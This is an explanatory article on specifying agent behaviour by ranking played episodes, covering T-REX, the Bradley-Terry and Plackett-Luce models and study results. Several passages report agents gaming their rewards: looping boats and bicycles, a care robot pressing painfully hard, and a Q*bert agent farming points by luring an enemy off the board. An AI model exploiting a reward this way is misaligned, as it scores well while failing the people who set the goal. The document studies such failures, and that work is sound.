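# Specifying agent behaviour by playing and ranking example episodes: tools for people who do not program

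## What does a user of such a tool do, and what does it replace?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Researchers have applied it to video games, robots and the cooling of data centres. The reward defines the task, and a programmer who knows the method normally has to write it. With the tools described here, the user instead plays the task a few times and ranks the attempts from worst to best, without writing any code. The software then works out a reward from that ranking.

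### The basic terms in one game

*Lunar Lander*, a small game in Gymnasium, a standard library of practice tasks, illustrates the vocabulary. A spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and must land on a pad. The *agent* is the program that flies it. At every step the agent receives an observation of eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one each for tilt and rate of turn, and a yes-or-no value for whether each leg touches the ground. The agent then picks one of four actions: fire the left, main or right engine, or do nothing. The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*, usually a neural network. An *episode* runs from the first push until the lander crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest.

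The *reward function* gives a number at each step. In this game the number rises as the lander nears the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points. Each frame of firing subtracts 0.3 points for the main engine and 0.03 for a side engine, so firing the main engine for 200 frames loses 60 points, three times what the agent gains by putting both legs down. The episode ends with 100 points added for a safe landing or subtracted for a crash. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over the episode, and a return of 200 counts as a solution. Training changes the policy over many episodes to increase the return, and the reward function is the only part of this process that refers to landing.

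### Why writing the reward takes an expert

"Come down gently on the pad" is clear to a person, but the program needs it as arithmetic on the eight numbers. The pad lies at coordinates (0, 0), but the game scales its horizontal and vertical coordinates differently, according to Gymnasium's notes, so the obvious formula for distance to the pad, √(x² + y²), weighs sideways and vertical errors unequally. An early revision of the game added the 10 points for leg contact and a deduction of 10 for losing contact. Without the deduction, a lander could collect the points at every bounce.

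The code is also easier to write when the observation is just eight numbers. If it were a camera image, the code would first have to find the lander among the pixels. *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (Rahtz, Fang and colleagues, 2019) gives this difficulty as a reason to look for other ways of specifying tasks.

An agent maximises whatever the formula rewards, even when the formula is wrong. Taylor's *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* (2023) describes a simulated bicycle that rode in circles and a boat that got stuck in a loop of rewards without completing its task. Designers mostly find and fix such faults by training an agent, watching it and changing the formula. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that the researchers behind eight publications on self-driving cars all said they had arrived at their rewards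 by trial and error.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard the tuning is for specialists. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, received the eight ingredients of a Lunar Lander reward, with explanations and pseudocode, and only had to choose the weights. Even the sign of a weight is easy to get wrong. One ingredient measures the change in distance to the pad, so a positive weight would reward the lander for moving away.

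Five of the eleven participants saw only the returns that their weights gave to pairs of recorded flights. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average. Agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of test flights, compared with 100% for the game's default reward, and the spread of the results is consistent with one reward working and four failing. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with a domain expert's preferences, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of test flights. Both groups were tiny. The study probably overstates the difficulty, because participants could not train an agent and watch it between adjustments, as practitioners normally do. However, the task was also easier in one way, because participants did not have to come up with the terms that the weights applied to.

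Language models can now do much of the coding. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six systems that write and revise rewards automatically, and reports that these rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. However, a high score did not guarantee acceptable behaviour. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. On a benchmark for simulated humanoids, nine of 67 learned policies passed 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the two raters, both authors of the study, judged all nine unnatural. Somebody still has to watch the agent and judge whether it does what they wanted, and ranking tools start from that judgement.

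### One session

Specialists often write reward functions on someone else's behalf. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) deals with the case where a practitioner chooses between reward functions to satisfy a domain expert. A ranking tool is meant to let the domain expert specify the behaviour without a practitioner.

Suppose that person wants the lander to come down slowly and upright, and does not care where. She opens the game in a browser and plays six episodes with the arrow keys. Two crash, one drifts off the screen, and three land, some more smoothly than others. At each step the software stores the eight numbers and the action she chose, so a 300-step flight produces 300 rows of data. She keeps the failures as examples of what to avoid.

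She then watches the replays and ranks them from worst to best. Ranking six episodes gives 15 pairwise comparisons (n(n−1)/2 for n episodes), and she never has to say how much better one flight is than another. The software adjusts the parameters of a reward function, often a neural network, until the order of the six episodes' returns matches her ranking as closely as possible. The result is the *learned reward*, which does not use the game's built-in score.

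The agent then trains on the learned reward, over far more episodes than any person would play. This step separates the approach from *behavioural cloning*, which copies the player's actions directly, including her clumsy ones. When training ends, she watches the result. The lander might hover just above the ground and never set down, because nothing in her six episodes distinguished hovering from a careful descent. She can rank the hovering episode near the bottom, play another that shows a clean touchdown, and repeat the fitting and training.

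Muslimani and colleagues offer a rough comparison between this kind of fitting and work by hand. Software used one person's 148 comparisons to choose weights for the same eight ingredients, and the resulting agents landed on the pad in 50% or 70% of flights, depending on the fitting method. The unaided practitioners had managed 20%. The test was uneven, because the software used about ten times as many comparisons as the practitioners saw. But the person who supplied those comparisons only had to watch clips and pick the better one.

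### Collecting episodes through a web page

Such a session begins by collecting played episodes from ordinary people, which requires a good deal of infrastructure that the player never sees. Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021) describe one open-source version, HIPPO Gym (Human Input Parsing Platform for OpenAI Gym), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*. OpenAI Gym is the collection of tasks that preceded Gymnasium.

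A participant follows a link, which also identifies the experiment. While she reads a consent form or fills in a questionnaire, the system starts a server for her alone. The server sends her browser a list of the buttons to display and the first picture of the game. When she presses a key, the browser sends it to the server. The researcher's code there interprets the key press and advances the game, and the server sends back the next picture. At the end, the server uploads the record to permanent storage and shuts down. If she walks away, the session times out, so the researcher pays only for time in use.

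The researcher chooses which controls appear, such as direction keys, pause, reset and a speed setting, which helps players whose reactions are too slow for the game. "Good" and "bad" buttons let a person judge an agent while it plays. In Taylor and colleagues' examples, people teach an agent to play Lunar Lander by demonstration and the brick-breaking game Breakout by pressing those two buttons.

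HIPPO Gym does not support the full session, because its listed inputs do not include a screen for ranking episodes. Its main purpose is to speed up learning on tasks that may already have a reward. In earlier work of this kind, three minutes of human guidance saved seven hours of training in simulated football. HIPPO Gym is also a tool for researchers, who still write the Python code that connects a game and an agent beforehand so that participants do not need to program.

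When a game runs on a distant server, it responds late, which spoils demonstrations of fast play. *NiceWebRL*, a newer platform (Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues, 2025), deals with this by computing the outcome of every possible key press in advance and sending all the resulting pictures to the browser, which immediately shows the one that matches the user's key press. The design of *SHARPIE*, another newer platform (Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues, 2025), includes a module for viewing and ranking episodes, though the platform was still under development at the time of the paper.

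### Three kinds of expertise

Researchers call very different people "non-experts", and claims about these tools are hard to judge until one knows which expertise the person lacks.

*Programming* is the ability to write a reward as working code. *Knowledge of reinforcement learning* means knowing what an agent will learn to do from that code. A reward given only for a completed landing matches the goal, but an untrained agent may land so rarely that it has almost nothing to learn from. Extra points for getting closer speed up learning but can also lead the agent to bounce or circle. *Skill at the task* is the ability to perform it, such as landing the craft, flying the plane or guiding a robot arm through a chore.

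A tool can remove one of these without removing the others. In *Supporting End Users in Defining Reinforcement-Learning Problems for Human-Robot Interactions*, Zhao, Littman and colleagues propose a graphical interface in which people pick a robot's observations, actions and rewards from menus instead of writing code. The user must still foresee what the agent needs to observe. For example, a person who wants to protect a robot from bullies may not realise that bystanders matter too. Too many observations or actions make learning very slow, and too few lead to a poor policy. The interface would therefore suggest corrections, but the paper presents only a design and a plan for testing it, with no results from users.

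Demonstration, by contrast, requires no code and little theory, but it does require skill at the task. As Taylor points out, a pilot can demonstrate how to fly a plane, while a layperson can still give positive or negative feedback or say which of several flights was better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), which introduced a method for learning rewards from ranked demonstrations, uses "non-expert" to mean someone trying to move a robot's arm by hand through a household chore. That person might be an excellent programmer. The practitioners who struggled with the eight weights were experts in the first two senses, and their skill at flying the lander was irrelevant.

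Playing and ranking together should in principle lower all three demands, since even a mediocre player can tell her better attempts from her worse ones. The user still needs to be able to recognise better behaviour.

### The origin in swarm robotics

The idea of relying only on a person's ability to compare attempts goes back to work on robot swarms. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted to train robots without a simulator, which needs a lot of computation for large swarms and becomes inaccurate when the robots differ slightly from one another. Their expert could not write a reward, because the goal concerned the whole swarm and nobody knew what each robot should do to achieve it. The researchers compare this to designing the behaviour of a single ant so that the colony achieves a given task. The expert could not demonstrate the behaviour either,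 since a person can hardly take the place of one robot among many. But she could watch two attempts and say which came closer to the goal.

In each round of the method, the robot carries out a policy, the expert ranks the result against earlier ones, the software updates its estimate of what the expert values, and the robot uses that estimate to search for a better policy to show next. The software describes each attempt by the share of time the robot spent in each situation its sensors could distinguish, and gives each situation a weight that fits the rankings. The robot produces all the demonstrations, whereas tools in which people also play episodes have a second source of examples.

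Akrour and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot in a maze, with infrared sensors that had a range of only 6 centimetres. The expert saw 39 policies on average before the robot reached the target. She had to see 140 when the robot used her verdicts directly, without an estimate of her preferences to filter out unpromising candidates.

A year later, the same authors tried to reduce the number of questions the expert has to answer. In *APRIL* (2012), the software chooses the next attempt by the estimated gain from the expert's answer. On two standard problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, APRIL needed about 15 rankings to match a method that starts from an expert's own demonstration.

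Formulas, not people, produced the rankings in these experiments. In the maze, a robot ranked higher if it got closer to the target or reached it sooner. In the cancer problem, a lower sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months ranked higher. Such *simulated rankings* take no human effort and are always consistent, so the counts of 39 policies and 15 rankings describe how much information the methods need from a perfectly consistent judge.

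## How does a ranking of played episodes become a reward function?

The robot in the early maze experiments could distinguish only a limited number of situations, so the software could give each one its own weight. A video game has far too many screens for that. Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which uses a neural network instead, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. The network can also score screens that never appeared in the ranked episodes. Later methods have often fitted rewards the same way. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), for example, does so for AI agents in businesses.

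### From scores to probabilities

The network takes one observation, s, and returns one number, r(s). The observation can be Lunar Lander's eight numbers or, in the Atari video games that Brown and colleagues used, the last four frames on the screen. They blanked out the score and the number of lives because the network might otherwise have learned to read the score and ignore the play. The network does not use the player's button presses, so a video of an episode is enough.

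The software adds up the scores of all the observations in an episode. For an episode A, this gives the return under the learned reward:

J(A) = r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(s_T)

It then needs a rule that connects two returns with a person's judgement. T-REX uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for data from paired comparisons:

P(A better than B) = exp(J(A)) / (exp(J(A)) + exp(J(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(J(A) − J(B))))

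The probability that one episode is ranked above another depends only on the difference between their returns. It is 0.5 when the returns are equal, 0.731 when the first episode leads by 1 and 0.953 when it leads by 3. The model therefore allows for human error and treats it as more likely when the returns are close. Some versions, such as the one in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), multiply the returns by a factor for the judge's reliability, but T-REX does not.

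A good fit gives high probabilities to the judgements that the user actually made. The measure of failure is the *loss*, a sum over all pairs in the ranking:

L = −Σ ln P(higher-ranked episode better than lower-ranked episode)

A pair adds almost nothing to the loss when P, the probability the model assigns to the correct ranking, is close to 1, and a lot when P is close to 0. At each training step, the software raises the scores in the better episode and lowers those in the worse one, in proportion to 1 − P. A pair with P = 0.98 therefore hardly changes the scores, while a pair with P = 0.27 changes them strongly. If an observation occurs equally often in both episodes, the two changes to its score cancel, so the network learns from the differences between the episodes.

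The user can rank the episodes by comparing pairs or by rating each one, but some methods learn from the ratings themselves. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes one such method.

### A worked example

Suppose each step in a small driving game is either on the road (R), on the grass (G) or at the finish (F). The user plays three episodes of four steps each. In episode A she stays on the road and finishes (RRRF). In B she cuts across the grass once and finishes (RGRF). In C she spends most of her time on the grass and never finishes (GGGR). She ranks A over B over C. The reward function here is three numbers, one for each kind of step, so no network is necessary.

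Take a reward of 0 for road, −1 for grass and 1 for the finish. The returns are then 1 for A, 0 for B and −3 for C. The Bradley-Terry formula gives these probabilities:

- A over B: a lead of 1, so 0.731
- B over C: a lead of 3, so 0.953
- A over C: a lead of 4, so 0.982

The loss is 0.313 + 0.049 + 0.018 = 0.380. If every step earned 0, all three probabilities would be 0.5 and the loss would be 3 × ln 2 = 2.079. Training that starts from a reward of 0 at every step would therefore move away from it.

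Most of the remaining loss comes from comparing A and B, which differ only in their second step. From that comparison, the software can learn only that road is better than grass.

The size of the rewards carries little information. Doubling all three leaves the order of the episodes unchanged but lowers the loss from 0.380 to 0.130, because every lead doubles too. As long as the ranking contains no contradictions, larger rewards always give a lower loss. Brown and colleagues therefore rescale the learned reward before training an agent on it.

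### The same episodes without a ranking

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the general problem of working out a reward from behaviour. In its usual form, as Bıyık describes it, someone who performs the task well, or nearly so, provides demonstrations, and the software looks for a reward under which those demonstrations are close to the best possible behaviour.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this problem ill-posed because several reward functions can lead to the same best policy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere is always a solution because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal under it. Ng and Russell, who did early work on the problem, therefore added a criterion for choosing a reward that separates good policies from bad ones.

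Without a ranking, the all-zero reward would make each of the user's three drives look perfect, including the one that never leaves the grass until its last step. Her ranking rules out that reward, and Brown and colleagues note that a single pair of unequally ranked episodes is enough to do so. They describe T-REX as looking for a reward that explains the order of the demonstrations, rather than one that justifies them, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does.

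The ranking also helps when the player is mediocre. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), common methods that fit a reward by likelihood tend to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did often, even if it was a mistake. The three drives contain four steps on grass and only two at the finish, so a method with this tendency could favour grass. With the ranking, the same four steps count against grass, because three of them come from the worst episode. Learning from the ranking can also make an agent better than the person who played, as happened with T-REX in seven of eight Atari games.

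### Rewards that fit the ranking and miss the goal

Many rewards can fit the same ranking. Suppose the reward is 1 for road and 0 for both grass and finish. The returns are now 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, which matches the user's order, but an agent trained on this reward would have no incentive to cross the finish line.

The loss is not enough to detect the mistake. The road-only reward has a loss of 0.754, higher than the 0.380 of the reward that values the finish, but doubling the road-only numbers lowers that loss to 0.272.

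This went wrong because the ranking doesn't require a step at the finish to be worth more than a step on the road. A ranks above B only if R > G, and B ranks above C only if R + F > 2G. Together, these conditions also place A above C.

The missing condition comes from episode D, in which the user drives along the road for all four steps and never finishes (RRRR). She ranks D below A, so F must be greater than R.

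| Episode | Steps | Return if R = 0, G = −1, F = 1 | Return if R = 1, G = 0, F = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | RRRF | 1 | 3 |
| B | RGRF | 0 | 2 |
| C | GGGR | −3 | 1 |
| D | RRRR | 0 | 4 |

The road-only reward ranks D above A, so it gives the user's opposite judgement a probability of only 0.269. Using larger numbers in the reward no longer helps, because it raises the probability of the wrong ranking. The reward that gives credit for reaching the finish assigns the user's judgement a probability of 0.731.

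Ranking D against B would give the software more information. Both have a return of 0 if the finish is worth 1. If she prefers B, the software would have to raise F so that the reward for finishing exceeds the penalty for a detour over the grass. But she has to play D before she can rank it, and a person who is trying to finish the course may never think of stopping short of the line.

The reward function can still be wrong in another way after she has ranked D. Adding 1 to every reward makes road earn 1, grass 0 and the finish 2. All four episodes have four steps, so every return rises by 4 and every probability stays the same. Comparing episodes of equal length therefore cannot distinguish the new rewards from the original ones. But the difference matters if the game stops at the finish and otherwise runs for ten steps. Under the original rewards, a quick finish, RRRF, earns 1 and ten steps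 on the road earn 0. Under the new ones, they earn 5 and 10, so the agent would do better by avoiding the finish.

There is also no general guarantee that a ranking will lead to the right reward. Kim and colleagues prove that, for some data, a reward fitted to rankings stays wrong by at least a fixed amount, while their own method gets arbitrarily close to the correct answer. However, their method needs an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance, which few users could supply. The proof also relies on specially constructed cases, so it does not show how often the problem arises in practice.

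### Why training uses short segments

Twelve ranked episodes give 66 pairwise comparisons, which is very little data for training a neural network. In one simulated running task, Brown and colleagues had as few as nine episodes, or 36 comparisons, to train networks with more than 130,000 adjustable parameters each. Such a network could easily reproduce the ranking by relying on some accidental detail of the episodes.

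To address this, the researchers cut the episodes into short segments and compared those. An episode in the running task lasted 1,000 steps and contained 951 different 50-step segments, so two episodes offered about 900,000 possible pairs. The researchers trained on 5,000 random pairs. For most of the Atari games, they used 6,000 pairs, with segments of 50 to 100 observations. In the running task, they also trained five networks on different random pairs and averaged the results to further protect against accidental details.

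Each segment inherits the rank of its episode, so nobody judges segments directly. Under the formal version of this rule in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020), any segment of a higher-ranked episode counts as better than any equally long segment of a lower-ranked one. *TROFI* (2025), which fits rewards to ranked episodes from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, also trains on partial episodes.

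The inherited labels are often wrong, since a good episode can have bad moments. In the driving game, A (RRRF) and B (RGRF) each yield three overlapping two-step segments. That makes nine pairs, and in every pair the segment from A is labelled better. If the finish is worth 1 and grass −1, six of the nine labels are right. One pair compares RF with an identical RF. The other two labels are wrong because they rank A's two RR segments above B's final RF, which reaches the finish.

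Random mistakes do limited damage if they are in the minority. If one kind of segment comes from the better episode four times out of five, the loss is lowest when the two returns differ by ln 4, or about 1.39, and the better kind still gets the higher return. Mistakes in a consistent direction are more harmful. Comparing the start of a good episode with the end of a bad one causes such mistakes, because a player has usually got further by the end.

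For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues therefore required that the segment from the better episode start no earlier than the segment from the worse one. In the driving example, this rule removes both wrong pairs and one correct pair. The rule improved results in the games, but it also means that late segments are preferred more often, so the network tends to give higher scores to later stages of an episode.

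That tendency suits a game in which the player steadily advances, but it is less suited to a contest in which a team can lose progress. Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, met this problem when they taught autonomous boats to play capture-the-flag. They argue that, with the timing rule, the reward cannot drop below its level in the earliest segments, even when a team falls behind.

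They compared whole episodes and, to save computation, kept only some of the steps in each. With whole episodes, a label cannot be wrong merely because the good or bad part of the attempt fell outside the segment shown. Brown and colleagues had already done something similar for the racing game Enduro, where an agent trained on a reward from short segments scored no points. They used 2,000 pairs of episodes, keeping only every third to sixth frame.

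Comparing whole episodes yields fewer comparisons. Crowley and colleagues could accept this because their software generated and ranked the episodes automatically. Someone who has played six episodes by hand has only 15 pairs to compare, although thinning out the episodes in different ways adds some variety.

### The probability of a whole ranking

Breaking a ranking into pairs treats each pair as a separate answer. The Plackett-Luce model, which *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) traces to work by Luce in 1959 and Plackett in 1975, gives a probability to the entire order at once. It describes ranking as a series of choices. The user picks the best episode, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For an order from best to worst, E₁ over E₂ over … over Eₙ, the probability is the product of these choices:

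P = Π exp(J(Eᵢ)) / (exp(J(Eᵢ)) + exp(J(Eᵢ₊₁)) + … + exp(J(Eₙ))), for i from 1 to n − 1

With only two episodes, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses it to fit rewards as T-REX does, by adding up the step scores and minimising the negative logarithm of the probability.

In the driving game, episodes A, B and C have returns of 1, 0 and −3, so the chance of picking A first is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰ + e⁻³) = 0.721. The chance of then picking B over C is 0.953. The whole ranking therefore has a probability of 0.687, compared with one in six, or 0.167, if every step earned 0.

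Multiplying the three pair probabilities gives 0.684, which is nearly the same. The product treats the answers as independent, so about 2.5% of the probability goes to circular answers, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a ranking cannot contain. The difference hardly matters in this example with a single user. Using whole rankings matters more when several people rank the same episodes and disagree.

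### When several users rank differently

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık et al., 2021) describes a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The top shelf has some space, but the household keeps cooked meals there. The middle shelf is for fruit, but it is full, so the robot might knock something down. The bottom shelf has plenty of room but holds toys. Reasonable people will rank these options differently without any of them making a mistake.

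A single Bradley-Terry reward treats disagreement between people as noise. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that if there are unlimited comparisons and each option can be given any score, the fitted reward orders the options by their Borda score, named after an 18th-century voting rule. An option's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for whenever the answers depend on information the software does not have, such as who is answering.

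Suppose 60% of the rankings put the top shelf first, the bottom shelf second and the middle shelf last, and 40% put the bottom shelf first, the middle second and the top last. The top shelf beats each alternative in 60% of the rankings, so it scores 0.6. The bottom shelf beats the top in 40% and the middle in all of them, so it scores the average, 0.7. The banana therefore goes on the bottom shelf with the toys, even though most of the rankings put the top shelf first.

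Some people would call that a fair compromise. Halpern and colleagues note that the rule favours options with broad acceptance over those with stronger but narrower support. But the result also depends on which options happen to be in the data. With everyone's preferences unchanged, the top shelf would come first if fewer than one in five of the robot's videos showed the middle shelf.

Myers and colleagues instead fit several rewards at once. Their model assumes that each ranking comes from one of a fixed number of reward functions, without knowing which. For two reward functions, the probability of a ranking is

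P(ranking) = α₁ P₁(ranking) + α₂ P₂(ranking)

where P₁ and P₂ are Plackett-Luce probabilities under the two rewards, and α₁ and α₂ are the shares of rankings that come from each. The software estimates the shares together with the rewards. Sorting the data by person would be simpler, but it leaves little data for each reward, and one person can want different things at different times. The researchers give the example of a timid driver who drives more aggressively when in a hurry.

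Anonymous pairwise comparisons are not enough to separate the groups. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four items. In one population, half the people rank them A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. In both populations, half the people prefer A to B, half prefer C to D, and everyone puts A and B above C and D, so questions about two or three items get the same mix of answers. Only a ranking of all four shows whether the people who prefer A to B are also the ones who prefer C to D.

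Myers and colleagues asked people to rank six videos at a time, enough in theory to separate two reward functions, by clicking on them from best to worst. In the banana study, 26 people worked in pairs and ranked clips from 351 recordings of a real robot. In a second study, 24 people ranked flights in Lunar Lander. Before each ranking, they saw an on-screen instruction either to land softly on the pad or to stay in the air as long as possible. The software had no access to this instruction.

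The test was to predict ten further rankings. Six videos can be ordered in 720 ways, so a blind guess has a 1 in 720 chance of being right. For Lunar Lander, the reported average log-likelihoods mean that the two-reward model gave the actual rankings a typical probability of about 1 in 370. The single-reward model gave them about 1 in 3,750, which is worse than guessing. For the banana, the probabilities were about 1 in 110 with two rewards and 1 in 180 with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

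The comparison somewhat favours the mixture, because the single-reward model learned only from each person's favourite video. In a better test, which used simulated users with two different rewards, both models learned from full rankings. As the number of rankings grew, the two-reward model's error fell, while the single-reward model's error typically stayed about the same.

The method requires more work from its designers than T-REX does. They have to choose the number of reward functions in advance, though in a simulation with five groups, assuming seven worked about as well as assuming five. They also have to write the features that the rewards weigh, such as the lander's final speed or the shelf the robot chose, whereas T-REX's network works directly from the observations. The method produces two rewards with their shares, so somebody has to decide which one the robot should follow when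 it picks up the banana.

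## Can the agent do better than the episodes it was shown?

Many users of a ranking tool will play badly. If the agent could only match their best episode, ranking episodes would offer little that copying them does not. The hope is that the agent can learn from a ranking of poor episodes what makes some better than others, and use this to outperform the player. Brown and colleagues tested this with T-REX, mainly on Atari games, where the built-in score makes it easy to compare the agent with the player.

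### Twelve poor episodes per game

For each of eight games, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the real score and saved copies of it at intervals while it was still a poor player. The copies played 12 episodes, which the researchers ranked by score. T-REX learned a reward from the ranking and the screen images, with the score blanked out. A new agent then trained on the learned reward for 50 million frames, and the researchers graded it by the real score.

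| Game | Best of the 12 episodes | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best episode in every game except Hero, and more than doubled its score in four. The last two columns show methods that imitate. BCO is behavioural cloning from video, which first infers the action between one frame and the next. GAIL trains an agent until a second network cannot distinguish its play from the demonstrator's. BCO scored below the average demonstration in all eight games. GAIL scored above it only in Space Invaders, although it received the recorded actions and ten episodes from the best of the saved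 copies. However, GAIL was not hard to beat, because earlier tests had found that methods like it failed on Atari even with nearly perfect demonstrations.

The T-REX column gives the best of three training runs, chosen by the real score. A user without that score would have to watch all three agents and pick one.

Poor demonstrations are also easier to beat than good ones. Brown and colleagues compare T-REX, which needed at most 66 comparisons per game, with an earlier method that used 3,400 comparisons and episodes that were on average 38 times better than T-REX's. The earlier method beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games, but it scored higher than T-REX in four of the seven games that both attempted.

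The same paper tested T-REX on simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. For a two-legged runner, the demonstrations were its nine worst episodes, the best of which covered 12.5 units. T-REX's agent covered 46.9, and an agent trained on the true reward covered 199. T-REX's agent crawled like the robot in the demonstrations, but faster, and came close to the best gait only when given better demonstrations. With a four-legged robot, T-REX's agent did much worse than the demonstrations, covering 7.3 units when the best episode had reached 54.6.

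For these robots, the researchers also tried ordering the episodes by when the learner had produced them, without judging their quality. The results were mostly similar, and the two-legged runner covered 51.4 units. A person who improves with practice might therefore get a usable ranking from the dates of her episodes. The ranking did not need to be exact, either. When the researchers randomly swapped neighbouring episodes in tests with a one-legged hopper, T-REX performed fairly well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Crowd workers made more mistakes than that in most of the Atari games.

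### Episodes by human novices

People play badly in different ways from half-trained programs, so Brown and colleagues ran a separate test on five games with recordings of human novices from the public Atari Grand Challenge dataset. They again chose 12 episodes per game and ranked them by score rather than by human judgement.

The agent beat the best human episode in three games: Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). In Ms. Pac-Man it scored 551, below even the novices' average of 818. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0, while the best novice scored 2,600. Both games require the player to navigate a maze while collecting objects and avoiding enemies.

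A small study by Penson, a high-school student, supports the same conclusion. In *Analysis Of T-REX Inverse Reinforcement Learning When Provided Natural Data* (2024), he played short episodes in a 6-by-6 grid, ranked them by the number of actions and gave T-REX between four and ten of them. In an empty room, the average return rose from 0.69 with four episodes to 0.95 with ten, out of a maximum of 1. When the agent had to fetch a key and open a door, the average was 0.01 with four episodes and 0.36 with ten. Penson had reached the goal in every episode he played, so the agent did much worse than its teacher on this second task.

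In his experiments, the result of training also depended a lot on luck. With four episodes in the empty room, seven of ten runs returned about 0.94 and the other three returned less than 0.15. Reporting only the best of three such runs would almost always hide the failures.

### Hero, Pong and Q*bert

Brown and colleagues also checked the learned rewards directly, using episodes much better than any T-REX was trained on. In five of the eight Atari games, the learned return rose with the real score. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest learned reward showed every alien destroyed and the protective barriers intact, although the aliens were never cleared in any demonstration. In Hero, Pong and Q*bert, the learned return followed the score less closely.

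In Hero, the player goes through a maze, blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies. Brown and colleagues attribute the zero score to this complexity. Crowley and colleagues suggest a further reason, that different parts of a long game are hard to compare. If one segment shows the player blasting a wall and another shows a rescue, ranking them gives little information about how to do either. The learned reward did give its lowest value to a screen on which the player's own bomb killed the character, but this was not enough to guide the agent through the maze.

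In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games in which neither side clearly won. This mistake is understandable because the demonstrations scored −15.6 on average and −6 at best, so the better ones were mostly those in which the player lost points more slowly. A rally that never ends loses no points. The agent learned to avoid losing rather than to win, but its score of −2 still beat the demonstrations.

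The opposite happened in Q*bert, where the agent got a huge score from a poor reward. It learned to repeatedly lure an enemy called Coily into jumping off the edge of the board, which earns points each time. None of the 12 episodes it was shown contained this trick. The agent scored 40 times as much as its best demonstration, but a user who wanted it to play the levels properly might well rank the agent's episodes last.

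*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that a learned reward can predict held-out preferences almost perfectly and still produce a bad agent. Training on this reward leads the agent into situations unlike those in the data, where the learned reward may be high and the true reward low. Irrelevant details that happen to be correlated with success make the problem worse, as do errors in the preferences and information missing from the observations.

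### A condition for beating the demonstrator

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved a condition under which the agent must do better than its demonstrator. They assume that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The features can be complicated, such as the outputs of a neural network's inner layers. Later rewards count for less, shrinking by a factor γ at each step. The agent is certain to beat the demonstrations' average return if

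J_best − J_demo > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

The left side is the best possible return minus the demonstrations' average return, both measured under the true reward. On the right, e is the learned reward's largest error in any situation, and d measures how differently the trained agent and the best policy behave. Specifically, d is the largest gap between their discounted totals for any one feature.

The theorem allows more error in the learned reward when the demonstrations are worse. Suppose γ is 0.99, the best possible return is 80, d is 10 and the demonstrations average 50. Then 200e must be less than 20, so the learned reward has to be accurate to within 0.1 everywhere. If the demonstrations average 75 instead, the left side is only 5, which is less than d, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

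The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a user cannot check it because every term depends on the true reward or the best policy. It also includes the error in every situation, even those that no episode reached, which is where the failures in Pong and Q*bert occurred.

The paper also calculates how quickly comparisons narrow down the possible rewards. If the comparisons were random, each would rule out about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven would rule out about 99% of them. Comparisons from a real ranking are less informative. With a weighted-sum reward, ranking 12 episodes gives 66 comparisons, but 55 of them follow from the 11 between episodes next to each other in the ranking.

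### Rankings made by adding noise

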